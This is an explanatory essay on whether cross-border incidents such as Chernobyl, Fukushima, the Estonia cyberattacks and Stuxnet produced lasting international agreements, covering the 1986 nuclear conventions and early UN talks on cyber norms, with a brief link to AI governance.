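# Do cross-border technology incidents produce lasting international cooperation?

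## What would count as lasting cooperation

Reactor accidents, computer attacks and epidemics can all cross borders, and after a bad one people tend to expect governments to agree on common rules, which they sometimes do. Within five months of the reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, states had concluded two binding treaties, one on warning each other of nuclear accidents and one on helping each other afterwards, according to The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics. No treaty followed the WannaCry attack of May 2017, in which ransomware locked files and demanded payment to release them. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) reports that WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a single day.

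Many people in AI policy expect that a *warning shot*, an event that makes a much larger future danger plain, would push governments to agree. Wilkinson and colleagues think binding rules for AI may become feasible only once a crisis makes inaction too damaging, so they want governments to draft treaty texts now. The Option Space is more doubtful that a crisis would bring agreement. It examines Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, and finds that even severe events led to agreements only where several conditions already held. In both accounts, a crisis mostly speeds up what institutions and experts had already prepared, and the harm alone is not enough.

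### Terms

People may call a new agency, a summit communiqué or a treaty "the response" to an incident, but only some of these involve a promise to anyone abroad, so we need to define the terms first.

A *cross-border technology incident* is an accident, attack or outbreak that involves or spreads through modern technical systems or networks and that harms or threatens several countries. Chernobyl and WannaCry are examples.

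*National hardening* is anything a state does at home after an incident without promising anything to other states, such as writing security rules, creating agencies or increasing budgets. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the US nuclear regulator reformed operator training and emergency planning. Regulators elsewhere took up the same lessons, but no foreign government gained any right to complain if the United States later dropped its reforms.

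A *norm* is a shared expectation about how states should behave, which may be written down without being law. *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (Finnemore and Hollis 2016) uses the standard political science definition, "collective expectations for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity", and adds that announcing a norm does not create one. Between 2004 and 2021, small UN Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs) negotiated reports on state conduct in cyberspace, and from 2019 to 2025 an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) opened the discussion to all UN member states. In 2015 a GGE wrote that states should not damage each other's *critical infrastructure*, the systems such as power, water, hospitals and payments that a society depends on. That statement is at least a proposed norm. Whether it is more depends on what states expect of one another and how they react when one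 ignores it.

A *political commitment* is a public promise between governments without legal force, such as the AI declaration from the UK's 2023 Bletchley Park summit. It has a date, a text and signatories, which a norm may lack. A *binding agreement* is a treaty or regulation that creates legal duties for the states that accept it. The Budapest Convention of 2001, for example, requires its members to outlaw certain computer crimes and cooperate in investigating them. A binding agreement may still have no means of enforcement.

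*Attribution* means establishing who caused an incident, and often saying so publicly. In 2014, for example, the US government blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures, and North Korea denied responsibility.

### How a crisis can produce an agreement

The usual explanation starts with the political scientist John Kingdon. His 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, drew on interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy to explain why some issues rise suddenly while others wait for years. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes Kingdon's three streams, which run through a political system more or less independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions, often long before any politician asks for one. The politics stream consists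 of elections, lobbying and the public mood. When the three meet, a *policy window* opens, a short period in which change is possible because attention, a ready solution and political will coincide. Someone still has to use the window, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs.

An incident mainly affects the problem stream. A *focusing event* is a sudden, visible harm that pushes a neglected problem onto the political agenda. Kingdon used the term loosely, to cover disasters, symbols that catch on and politicians' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland limits it to rare events with a specific time and place that cause harm or suggest worse to come, are concentrated on a particular area or community, and become known to officials and the public at almost the same time. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) examined natural disasters and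 industrial accidents and found that most such events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. They could also mobilize interest groups, some trying to widen the debate and others to contain it.

The hijackers of 11 September 2001 carried weapons through airport checkpoints and breached cockpit doors that did not lock. Congress legislated on both weaknesses. But according to Birkland's *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), campaigners also used the attacks to press for better bomb detection and tighter controls on airport staff, which had little to do with how the attacks worked. Most of these ideas were years old, and the attacks gave their supporters a chance to combine them.

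The Option Space lists five conditions that seem to favour an international agreement: an existing institution that can convene states and draft quickly, clear evidence of what caused the harm, damage in several countries, aligned political incentives, and a solution ready for use. These fit Kingdon's scheme fairly well. Clear causes and cross-border damage make the problem hard to deny, the institution and the solution belong to the policy stream, and the incentives belong to the politics stream.

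Kingdon's theory is hard to apply to treaties, however, because it describes one government and a treaty needs many. Even within one country, a proposal that reaches the agenda may not be adopted. Signé describes later work that separates an "agenda window", in which a proposal takes shape, from a "decision window", in which it has to survive vetoes and gather a large enough coalition. Between states, every government whose consent matters has its own politics stream, and the windows have to open at roughly the same time, which may not happen. Birkland notes that after the Fukushima reactor accident of 2011, the debate about nuclear power revived in the United States and Europe as well as in Japan, and different countries drew different conclusions.

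### Why it often does not

In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage cycle in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, grows enthusiastic about solving it, learns what that would cost, and gradually loses interest. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested a version of this on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government set up, replaced or abolished an organisation. This activity came in waves but did not fall back to its starting level. In five policy areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, it averaged 66 percent more after the peak decade than before it. Some of that increase probably reflects the general growth of the federal government, but Peters and Hogwood also offer a plausible explanation, that a surge of interest leaves behind agencies whose staff and clients have reasons to keep them going. A summit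 declaration usually creates no such staff or clients, so it will last only if somebody turns it into an office, a budget or a routine before attention fades.

Blame for an incident divides states. Finnemore and Hollis describe how a skilled network attacker can stay anonymous or plant evidence that points to somebody else, which lets any accused government say it was framed. Russia did so when Estonia blamed it for a wave of attacks in 2007, as did North Korea over the Sony attack. States also act through criminals and volunteers whom they can disown. The accused government is often the one whose signature would matter most, and it is unlikely to join talks that presume its guilt. It might, however, sign a general rule against such attacks without conceding much, since it already denies having carried one out.

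States can disagree about what an event means even when they agree on its cause. In *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, Petridou, Sparf and colleagues treat calling something a crisis as a political act. After Three Mile Island, supporters of nuclear power argued that the accident was a success because the layers of safety equipment had worked and no one had died.

The most obvious obstacle to cooperation is that a government can strengthen its defences at home without other countries' consent. Birkland's study of school shootings in the United States offers a parallel. The public blamed guns, violent games, bad parenting and poor funding, but Congress mostly passed tougher penalties and money for school security, which were within its power. Similarly, a government that has just suffered a cyberattack can create an agency or rewrite a regulation on its own, while a treaty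 may take years and may also restrict its own spies. Wilkinson and colleagues report that Britain centralised its handling of cyber crises after WannaCry, but that the international result was minimal because no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready. Stronger defences at home may also weaken the case for a treaty, since a state that feels safer has less to gain from one.

### Four tests

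All this makes it easy to overrate a response or dismiss it too quickly. The same four questions help in judging the response to a reactor accident, a computer worm, a virus or an AI failure.

1. Would the measure exist without the incident? The question is about adoption. A text that experts drafted years earlier can still pass if states had shown no sign of accepting it until the incident. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that crises rarely create mechanisms from scratch, so a demand for wholly new ideas would fail nearly everything.

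2. Does it include the states able to repeat the harm? After a reactor accident those are the states that run reactors. After a cyberattack they are the states with capable hackers, or with capable criminals on their territory. An agreement among victims can help them warn one another, but it puts no limit on the source of the danger.

3. Does it commit them to anything new? Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, took on the cheerful finding that states mostly comply with their treaties. They accepted the finding and rejected the comfort. States often comply because they write treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. Perfect compliance is therefore weak evidence of cooperation, and one has to compare the text with what the signatories were already doing.

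4. Is it still in use five years on, including in a later incident? Birkland looks for an event's effect on the agenda in the two years after it, so a measure that works at five years has probably outlived the attention that produced it. The cut-off is rough. Use in a later incident matters because a hotline that nobody rings can stay on the books for decades. For anything that governments agreed after 2021, the answer in December 2026 can only be provisional.

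An agreement can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose that a *supply-chain attack*, an intrusion that reaches many victims through a product or update they all trust, stops the water pumps in six countries. Eight months later, thirty governments, including those six, pledge to warn each other of such intrusions within 24 hours. The pledge passes three tests because nobody had considered it before the attack, none of the thirty governments had shared warnings that fast, and six years later a warning under the pledge lets another country isolate its pumps in time. It fails the membership test because the government whose hackers wrote the malicious update did not join.

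Suppose the thirty had wanted that government to join, and had weakened the text until it asked only for "appropriate cooperation". The government signs, since it would say it already cooperates appropriately. The pledge now passes the membership test but fails the novelty test. Negotiators often face this trade-off, which is one reason a long list of signatories can mislead. A measure can also fail these tests and still be useful. National hardening fails both by definition, yet it may protect more people than a treaty would.

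### After the incident, or because of it

The question about cause is the hardest of the four, because it is easy to infer a cause from the order of events. Birkland cites research by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who found that American civilian nuclear power was for practical purposes dead by 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident. The closed circle of officials and legislators behind it had also broken up by then. Many people still believe the accident caused the industry's collapse, and plans for new plants did dwindle by the early 1980s.

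The Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, is a more mixed case. By Birkland's account, the American right had long wanted many and perhaps most of its provisions. The attacks plausibly explain why the law passed when it did, but they explain much less of what was in it.

The same mistake is easy to make with international cases. Wilkinson and colleagues credit WannaCry with helping to clarify which targets, such as hospitals, are off-limits to states in cyberspace, and say that the UN norms resulted. But according to their own footnote, those norms come from the experts' report of 2015, two years before the attack. WannaCry may have strengthened an existing expectation, but that is a smaller claim and harder to prove.

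Hindsight is another source of bias. Petridou and colleagues stress that nobody can know beforehand whether an event will become a focusing event, and Birkland concedes that the theory works backwards, from effects to causes. Anyone who collects only the disasters that changed policy will find that disasters change policy, so the sample must also include incidents that did not.

Some evidence helps to show whether an incident caused the cooperation that followed it. Drafts dated before the incident show what had already been proposed. The pace of talks before and after it shows whether they sped up, and negotiators' records sometimes show what they thought they were responding to. The best evidence is a comparable incident with a different outcome. Nuclear power comes closest to providing this comparison, with three major accidents between 1979 and 2011 and the same international agency throughout.

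## Three nuclear accidents and the treaties of 1986

Civilian nuclear power has had three accidents that changed policy in many countries: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Each time, governments could turn to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, a body affiliated with the United Nations whose members included the United States and the Soviet Union. They did not agree on a treaty after Three Mile Island. After Chernobyl they agreed on two treaties in 1986, on warning and assistance, and a third in 1994. After Fukushima they endorsed a plan that was not legally binding.

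### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve in one of the reactors at Three Mile Island stuck open, while an instrument in the control room indicated that it had closed. Coolant escaped as steam, the operators misread the situation, and part of the core melted. Stephen Burns (2018), in *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 101*, puts the radiation dose at the edge of the site at about one millisievert, less than half of what an average person receives from natural sources in a year. Burns worked on the response to all three accidents, first at the US nuclear regulator and later at the Nuclear Energy Agency, which publishes the bulletin and is part of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

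Before the accident at Three Mile Island, operators at two other plants, Davis-Besse in Ohio and Beznau in Switzerland, had caught the same fault in time. The US regulator knew about Davis-Besse but never got the lesson to Three Mile Island, and it learned of Beznau only after the accident. American power companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants, compares their performance and circulates incident reports, so a badly run plant has to answer to its peers as well as to the regulator.

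The NEA began work on an international system for reporting incidents in 1978, a year before the Three Mile Island accident. Fischer (1997) writes in *History of the IAEA* that the IAEA had long wanted a worldwide system but had met resistance, apparently because reports could embarrass a manufacturer or operator. The accident spurred both agencies, and the IAEA opened the system to its own members in 1983. The IAEA also created Operational Safety Review Teams, groups of experts who visit a plant for about three weeks at its government's request and then send recommendations, which the government may ignore. Fischer writes that Western and developing countries with nuclear plants generally took the accident seriously and had no serious accident in the next 18 years. The Soviet nuclear industry seems to have learned little from it.

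The Option Space argues that Three Mile Island revealed no gap in international law, but some officials at the time saw one. The United States pushed for a convention on emergency assistance, an idea that had aroused little enthusiasm since the 1960s, and the IAEA convened experts to study it. They produced two sets of voluntary guidelines, one in 1984 on helping a country after an accident and one in January 1985 on warning neighbours of a release that might cross a border. Experts from 19 countries, including the Soviet Union and the United States, took part in the second. Neighbouring states could copy the guidelines into their own agreements.

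### April to September 1986

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded at 1.23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April, during a test for which the operators had switched off safety systems. Soviet authorities evacuated the nearby city of Pripyat on Sunday without telling other governments what had happened. Shortly before seven on Monday morning, staff at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden found radioactivity that they could not explain. Christer Persson, a meteorologist at the Swedish weather service, told Kyiv Post that he had helped alert the authorities. Diplomats pressed Moscow for information, and that evening Soviet television broadcast a terse statement that confirmed damage to a reactor and aid for those affected but did not mention fallout. UPI (1986) reported that the Soviet Union had never before acknowledged a nuclear accident.

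The next day, Swedish and West German officials said that Moscow had asked them how to put out a reactor fire, the Los Angeles Times reported. On 30 April the Soviet foreign ministry closed Kyiv to diplomats and foreign journalists, while the White House called on Moscow "to fulfil its international obligations" and inform the world, according to reports archived by the Bulgarian news agency BTA. No global treaty explicitly required such notice of reactor accidents, although some lawyers thought customary law did.

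In early May Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, travelled to Moscow and flew over the site, becoming the first foreigner to inspect it. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Radio Moscow was still calling the damage "insignificant". The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, first addressed the country about the accident on 14 May. He accused the West of exploiting the accident, and the British embassy found "no real hint of apology" in the speech, according to a telegram published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. But Gorbachev also said he was open to a stronger international system for warning, assistance and plant safety.

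A week later the IAEA's board commissioned two conventions. Experts from 62 countries drafted both within five weeks, finishing by mid-August (Watanabe 1987, *Multilateral conventions*). Soviet and foreign specialists did not meet in Vienna to review the causes of the accident until late August. Fischer describes the Soviet delegates as frank about most of the defects in the reactor's design and operation, though still inclined to blame the operators. Later analyses put more of the blame on the design. The negotiators therefore finished their drafts before they had a full account of why the reactor exploded, but they did not need one because a duty to warn does not depend on the cause.

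A special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted both conventions on 26 September. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident needed the consent of only three states and entered into force a month later. The Convention on Assistance took effect in February 1987. Fischer calls this a speed record for intergovernmental agreements.

### How guidelines became treaty text

The drafters could move fast partly because they had earlier guidelines to copy. The IAEA's published record of the negotiations includes both sets of guidelines and the working drafts. The notification convention clearly borrows from the guidelines. The table compares the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) with the treaty text as reproduced by the Centre for International Law, *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

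| | Guidelines, January 1985 | Convention, September 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Neighbouring states that choose to | Any state that joins |
| What triggers a warning | A release that has crossed or might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | A release that has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State" |
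| Contact points | Reachable 24 hours a day | "Available continuously" |
| Data to send | Facility, time and nature of the accident, the release, weather and water conditions, monitoring results, protective measures | The same, plus the known or assumed cause and the predicted behaviour of the release |
| Confidentiality | Recipients keep the data confidential | Recipients may use the data freely unless the sender gave them in confidence |
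| Preparation | Exchange data about plants in advance, hold joint exercises | No such duty |

The accident led the drafters to turn advice for neighbouring countries into a duty for all members and to make the information more public. In return, they dropped most of the joint planning, which would have let foreign officials regularly see how a plant was run.

Under the convention, a state whose accident meets the trigger must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the states that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then "promptly" send the data listed in the table and keep them up to date. The IAEA passes the warning on. The convention sets no deadline in hours and no level of radiation at which the duty begins. The state where the accident happened judges whether the release matters to other states. Norbert Pelzer, one of the lawyers Burns cites, wondered whether the Soviet Union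 would have had to report Chernobyl if the convention had already been in force.

The convention also gives the IAEA no power to investigate a suspected accident in a state that reports nothing. Its list of covered facilities does not include nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers promised to report accidents involving them voluntarily. A state may refuse in advance to let arbitrators or the International Court of Justice settle disputes, and may withdraw on a year's notice. Carlton Stoiber, whom Burns quotes, describes both conventions as full of "weasel words". The assistance convention requires states to tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could offer, but also lets them opt out of its dispute procedures.

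### What had to wait

The 1986 talks left out reactor safety standards, the subject on which Soviet designs looked worst. A debate about those standards could have turned into an attack on the Soviet Union and stalled the rest of the talks. Burns describes the narrower aim as a choice of "easy wins" to restore public trust.

Some of the gap closed without a treaty. In 1989 nuclear plant managers from around the world held the first meeting of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. WANO extended INPO's system of peer evaluation worldwide. Demand for the IAEA's voluntary reviews also rose, and the requests now came mostly from industrialised countries, including West Germany and Sweden. By the end of 1995, 79 teams had visited 69 plants in 28 countries, up from only a handful of visits before the accident.

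The treaty on safety took until 1994. IAEA staff had argued for one since the 1960s without success. In 1990 the members of the European Community proposed a conference, and there in 1991 Germany's environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, suggested a convention. By then German reunification and the collapse of the Soviet Union had increased support for the idea, because Western governments were worried about the Soviet-built reactors in Eastern Europe. Chernobyl was a reason for the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but it is harder to say that it was the main one.

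The convention obliges members to have a regulator that is independent of any body promoting nuclear power, to license and inspect plants, and to upgrade unsafe ones or close them as soon as practically possible. At least every three years, members meet to review one another's reports. The lawyers who negotiated it called it an "incentive" convention, meaning that encouragement and the example of others would lead states to improve their plants. It provides for no outside inspectors or penalties. The drafters relied on the IAEA's general safety principles and left its detailed technical standards as advice. Some critics called the convention toothless and compared it unfavourably with the rules for aviation and shipping. Burns reports that later assessments of the incentive approach have been more favourable, though still cautious.

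Negotiations on compensation went even more slowly. Two compensation treaties existed in 1986, but the Soviet Union belonged to neither, so foreign farmers who had lost crops had little hope of recovering anything from it. States linked the two treaties in 1988, but took until 11 years after the accident to revise one and longer to revise the other. States also adopted a new treaty in 1997 to provide extra funds, but it entered into force only in 2015.

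### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident received the same top rating on the IAEA's severity scale as Chernobyl. In September the IAEA's members endorsed an action plan that reviewed safety standards, emergency response and the legal framework but created no new legal duties. The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety also held an extraordinary meeting on how their reviews should change (NEA, 2013).

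Switzerland then proposed amending the convention to oblige states to design new plants so that an accident could not contaminate land far from the site for years, and to upgrade older plants towards the same goal. Upgrades could have been very expensive for countries with ageing reactors, and the United States was among the opponents. In February 2015 a diplomatic conference dropped the amendment and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which has much the same aim but is not binding. According to the IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety*, the accident did lead to stronger peer reviews and better practical arrangements under the two 1986 conventions.

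### Why the outcomes differed

In all three cases, the source was soon undisputed, and the same agency was available, with both blocs or their successors as members. These conditions probably explain why Chernobyl led to agreements so quickly, but they cannot explain why the other two accidents did not.

The three accidents differed in how much harm they did abroad. Three Mile Island released very little radioactive material, and winds carried most of the fallout from Fukushima over the Pacific. Chernobyl contaminated food across much of Europe, and governments set such different limits that strawberries could be legal in one country and banned in another. Foreign governments could also measure the fallout themselves, so they had grounds for complaint whatever Moscow said.

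The level of preparation also differed. In 1979 the IAEA had model agreements on emergency assistance, which Watanabe notes it had circulated in 1967, but experts did not finish both sets of guidelines until 1985. In 1986 the drafters could copy those guidelines. But the guidelines had remained optional for more than a year until the accident, so preparation alone did not produce a treaty either.

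I think the outcomes also depended on how much governments were asked to accept. The Soviet government could accept a duty to warn about future accidents without admitting that it had broken any rule in April 1986, and with little effect on its reactor programme. By 2011 the easy agreements already existed, and the remaining step was to make expensive safety standards binding, which states had avoided in 1986 and 1994. Three accidents that differ in several ways are too few to show how much each factor mattered.

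### The conventions in use

In 1987 Brazil became the first country to ask for help under the assistance convention, after scavengers in Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source. Japan began reporting to the IAEA on the day of the 2011 earthquake.

The notification convention worked much less well in 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission. Russia's weather service measured 986 times the usual background near Mayak, a nuclear complex in the southern Urals, according to *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017). The state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, denied any incident. World Nuclear News (2020) reported on a study that found the most likely source was a reprocessing plant in the southern Urals. An international commission investigated but reached no joint conclusion, which ENSREG,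 the group of European nuclear regulators, said it regretted. The amounts that reached other European countries were very small, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report even if there had been an accident. Lawyers had pointed out this weakness in the convention thirty years earlier.

The war in Ukraine presents a different difficulty because Russia and Ukraine both claim the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, which Russian forces seized in March 2022. Ukraine has told the IAEA about shelling and power cuts there, and in September 2022 the IAEA stationed its own staff at the plant. Much of this reporting goes beyond the notification convention, which requires a warning only if a significant release across a border has happened or may happen. Both countries are members of the convention, but it places the duty to warn on the state whose facility has the accident or which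 controls the company running it. After a serious release, each might leave the warning to the other, or they might send contradictory warnings.

### The four tests

There is good evidence that Chernobyl led to the notification convention, because states had the guidelines for over a year and made them binding only after the accident. Membership is also broad. The NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, including four international organisations and every state with a working nuclear power plant. North Korea, which runs reactors for its weapons programme, signed but is not on the list.

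The notification convention barely passes the novelty test. It gives Russia a specific treaty duty to warn Sweden of an accident, which the Soviet Union did not have in April 1986. But a government that wants to hide an accident can still decide that the release was not significant, as the ruthenium case suggests. The convention is most useful when a government is willing to report and needs to know whom to call and what to send. It also passes the durability test, since the contact points and the IAEA's role remain in place after forty years and countries continue to join. Kenya's nuclear energy agency, NuPEA, says that in June 2026 the cabinet approved accession to a group of nuclear safety conventions.

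The evidence that an accident led to the Convention on Nuclear Safety is weaker, for the reasons above, but the convention requires more of its members, including an independent regulator and the closure of plants that cannot be made safe. Members were still using and strengthening its review meetings after Fukushima, though the attempt to go further failed because of cost. The 2011 action plan meets the criteria for cause and membership, but it was not legally binding, and its lasting results are mostly improvements to arrangements that states had made after Chernobyl.

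## Estonia, Stuxnet and the first UN rules for cyber operations, 2007 to 2015

Unlike Chernobyl's neighbours, a government that suffered a cyberattack in the 2000s usually had neither proof of the source nor an agency able to draft treaties. There was only a slow discussion at the UN, which Russia had started in 1998. Two attacks then drew worldwide attention, one on Estonia in 2007 and another, revealed in 2010, on an Iranian uranium plant. In 2015 the UN discussion produced eleven voluntary norms, but the dates only partly support the view that these were a response to the attacks.

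### The attacks on Estonia

In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of central Tallinn over Russian objections. For about three weeks, attackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic until many stopped working, a method called distributed denial of service. *Testing Norms Concepts against Cybersecurity Events* (Kazakova, Healy and colleagues, 2021), a draft report for the UN's Internet Governance Forum, lists parliament, ministries, banks, newspapers and broadcasters among the targets. Estonia already ran much of its government and banking online, so the attacks disrupted everyday life. They did little damage to equipment, partly because most were crude.

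Estonia accused Russia, but experts from NATO and the European Commission found no proof that the Russian government had taken part. Accounts of the help Estonia received differ. Kazakova and colleagues write that NATO's slow reaction showed it had no coherent cyber doctrine. *2007 cyber attacks on Estonia*, from NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that works with the alliance, credits NATO and many individual countries with helping Estonia recover. Both accounts could be right, because individual allies can send help before the alliance has a plan.

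NATO's defence ministers received an assessment of the alliance's own cyber defences in October 2007, and NATO approved a cyber defence policy in January 2008, less than a year after the attacks on Estonia. That spring, NATO offered help against cyber attacks to any member that asked for it at a summit in Bucharest, and the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence opened in Tallinn. The centre does research and runs training and exercises, but it does not defend anyone's networks.

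The attacks sped up these measures but did not inspire all of them. Estonia had first proposed such a centre in 2004, the year it joined NATO. According to *Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence*, an entry in the public online database LittleSis, allied leaders had already listed cyberattacks among the threats to their common security at their 2006 Riga summit. The attacks then won other members' support for Estonia's proposal, much as Chernobyl had won support for the IAEA's 1985 guidelines.

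Estonia also strengthened its own defences. Soon after the attacks, it adopted its first national cybersecurity strategy. According to *Cyber deterrence*, published by Hybrid CoE, a European centre that studies hybrid threats, Estonia later avoided serious harm from campaigns that hit many other countries. When Georgia came under cyberattack during its 2008 war with Russia, Estonia sent two specialists there for about ten days, according to a leaked US embassy cable published by the news site Scoop. The cable also reports that the new centre in Tallinn had begun to study whether a cyberattack could trigger Article 5 of NATO's treaty, under which members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all.

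### The Tallinn Manual

The centre invited a group of independent experts to set out how existing international law applies to cyber operations, mainly the law on when states may use force and how they must fight. They circulated a draft in 2012 and published the *Tallinn Manual*, the centre's best-known product, in 2013. It contains 95 rules with a commentary on each. The experts wrote in a personal capacity, and the manual does not bind any state, including NATO members.

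The UN Charter forbids the use of force between states, but it was written in 1945 with soldiers and bombs in mind. Under Rule 11 of the experts' draft, a cyber operation would count as force when its "scale and effects" match those of a physical operation that would count. Opening a dam would probably qualify, but flooding a newspaper's website with traffic would not. The attacks on Estonia were hard to classify as force by that standard, but by 2012 the experts also knew about Stuxnet, which was a better example.

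### What Stuxnet did at Natanz

Stuxnet is a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. A security company in Belarus identified it in June 2010, after it had spread well beyond its target, a plant at Natanz in Iran. Thousands of centrifuges there spun uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope that can fuel a reactor or, at much higher concentrations, a bomb.

The control systems at Natanz were not connected to the internet, so Stuxnet had to travel on removable drives. According to Kazakova and colleagues, the attackers first infected five Iranian organisations, at least four of them contractors to the plant whose staff could carry the worm inside. The worm infected other computers around the world but did them no physical damage, because it attacked only when it found a particular type of Siemens controller connected to particular frequency converters, which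 set a motor's speed.

Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, reconstructed the attack from the security company Symantec's analysis of the code. Iran's centrifuges were designed to run at about 1,064 cycles per second. Stuxnet was programmed to make the converters speed them up towards 1,410 for 15 minutes. At that speed, the tube wall would move at about 443 metres per second, close to the limit of its aluminium. The worm would then wait 27 days, slow the motors almost to a standstill for 50 minutes, return them to normal, and repeat the cycle after another 27 days. It also switched off the converters' warnings. According to Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, operators were watching old recordings of normal readings while the machines broke, and managers blamed human error.

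The usual figure of about 1,000 damaged centrifuges is an estimate. Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, derived it from the IAEA's inspection reports. Between November 2009 and late January 2010, Iran disconnected 11 of the 18 groups of 164 centrifuges in one section of its Natanz plant, and it replaced about 1,000 machines, more than a tenth of those installed. Officials close to the IAEA put ordinary breakage at up to ten percent a year. Albright and colleagues called their assessment preliminary. They could not confirm that Natanz used the converters that Stuxnet looked for, and they considered faulty manufacturing as another explanation. The close match between the speeds in Stuxnet's code and those of Iran's centrifuges made sabotage more likely.

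Stuxnet probably achieved less than its fame suggests. Iran's output of enriched uranium rose during the same months, though it stayed far below the machines' designed capacity. In February 2011 the same institute concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the growth of Iran's stockpile, according to the Iran Times. Ralph Langner, a control-system specialist who analysed the code, thought its creators wanted slow, cumulative damage rather than one big breakdown. Even so, *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) calls it the first network attack known to have caused physical damage across a border.

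### Why nobody sought a ban

The main public account of Stuxnet's origin comes from David Sanger of the New York Times, who interviewed American officials and reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it. According to Aanonsen's summary of this and later accounts, Israel was pressing for an air strike on Natanz and President George W. Bush doubted that diplomacy would work, so he asked his staff for a third option. Neither government has acknowledged the operation.

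Before Stuxnet was discovered, those behind it had a practical reason for secrecy, since the sabotage worked best while the Iranians blamed themselves. Afterwards they also had a legal reason, which Marco Roscini, a scholar of international law, explained in Arms Control Law's *Did Stuxnet breach the UN Charter's 'Principles'?* (2012). If Stuxnet was a use of force, it was illegal even if Iran was breaking its nuclear commitments, because a state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack. If it fell short of force, those responsible could try to defend it as a lawful countermeasure against Iran's own violations. The Tallinn experts concluded that it was a use of force, and some considered it an armed attack, which could have entitled Iran to strike back. Roscini agreed that it was a use of force but not that it was an armed attack. A government that admitted responsibility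 would therefore have strengthened Iran's legal case. A new rule against such operations would also have removed an option that the suspected governments evidently wanted to keep.

Iran was slow to present itself as a victim. In November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of its atomic energy organisation, said that staff had caught the virus before it could do any harm. A few days later President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad conceded problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges". In September 2012 Salehi, by then foreign minister, told a UN meeting that the attacks were nuclear terrorism and a grave violation of the Charter. Roscini thought this might be Iran's first official position on the legality of Stuxnet in an international forum. According to Capital FM's *Iran demands UN action against killers of nuclear scientists* (2012), Salehi wanted the Security Council to act against the states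 responsible for cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations. In effect Iran was asking the Council to enforce existing law rather than proposing a new rule.

Iran had good reasons to stop there. The Security Council, where the United States has a veto, had already imposed four rounds of sanctions on Iran's enrichment programme. A serious investigation would also have needed access to the control systems at Natanz. Albright and colleagues report that Iran had never let the IAEA examine this equipment closely, and that Siemens had stopped selling controllers to Iran, so any that Iran acquired later were probably smuggled.

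Iran also seems to have concluded that it needed such weapons itself. In August 2012 a virus called Shamoon disabled about 35,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, which Finnemore and Hollis put at nearly three-quarters of the company's total. Many, including Aanonsen, attribute the attack to Iran.

Other governments were also expanding their cyber capabilities. US Cyber Command, the American military headquarters for network operations, began work in May 2010, a month before anyone identified Stuxnet, so the discovery cannot explain its creation. NATO declared cyberspace a domain of military operations in 2016. Aanonsen argues that Stuxnet shaped what strategists came to expect from cyber operations, because it let them imagine replacing an air strike with something less likely to start a war. Some researchers, such as Lennart Maschmeyer, doubt that these operations achieve much,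 since attackers who want more speed or damage tend to lose control. But governments kept investing in them, and states that expect to use cyber operations have little reason to ban them.

### The UN talks before Stuxnet

Russia brought the subject to the UN in 1998 with a draft resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. According to *The United Nations, Cyberspace and International Peace and Security* (2017), a history by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Russia was worried about the lead in military computing that the United States had shown in the 1991 Gulf War. In 2000 it proposed principles that would outlaw "information weapons". Western governments distrusted the plan, partly because rules on "information" could restrict what people said online as well as protect networks. The plan also gave no role to the private companies and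 technical bodies that dealt with many of the risks. And no country with advanced military technology wanted to discuss its capabilities in public.

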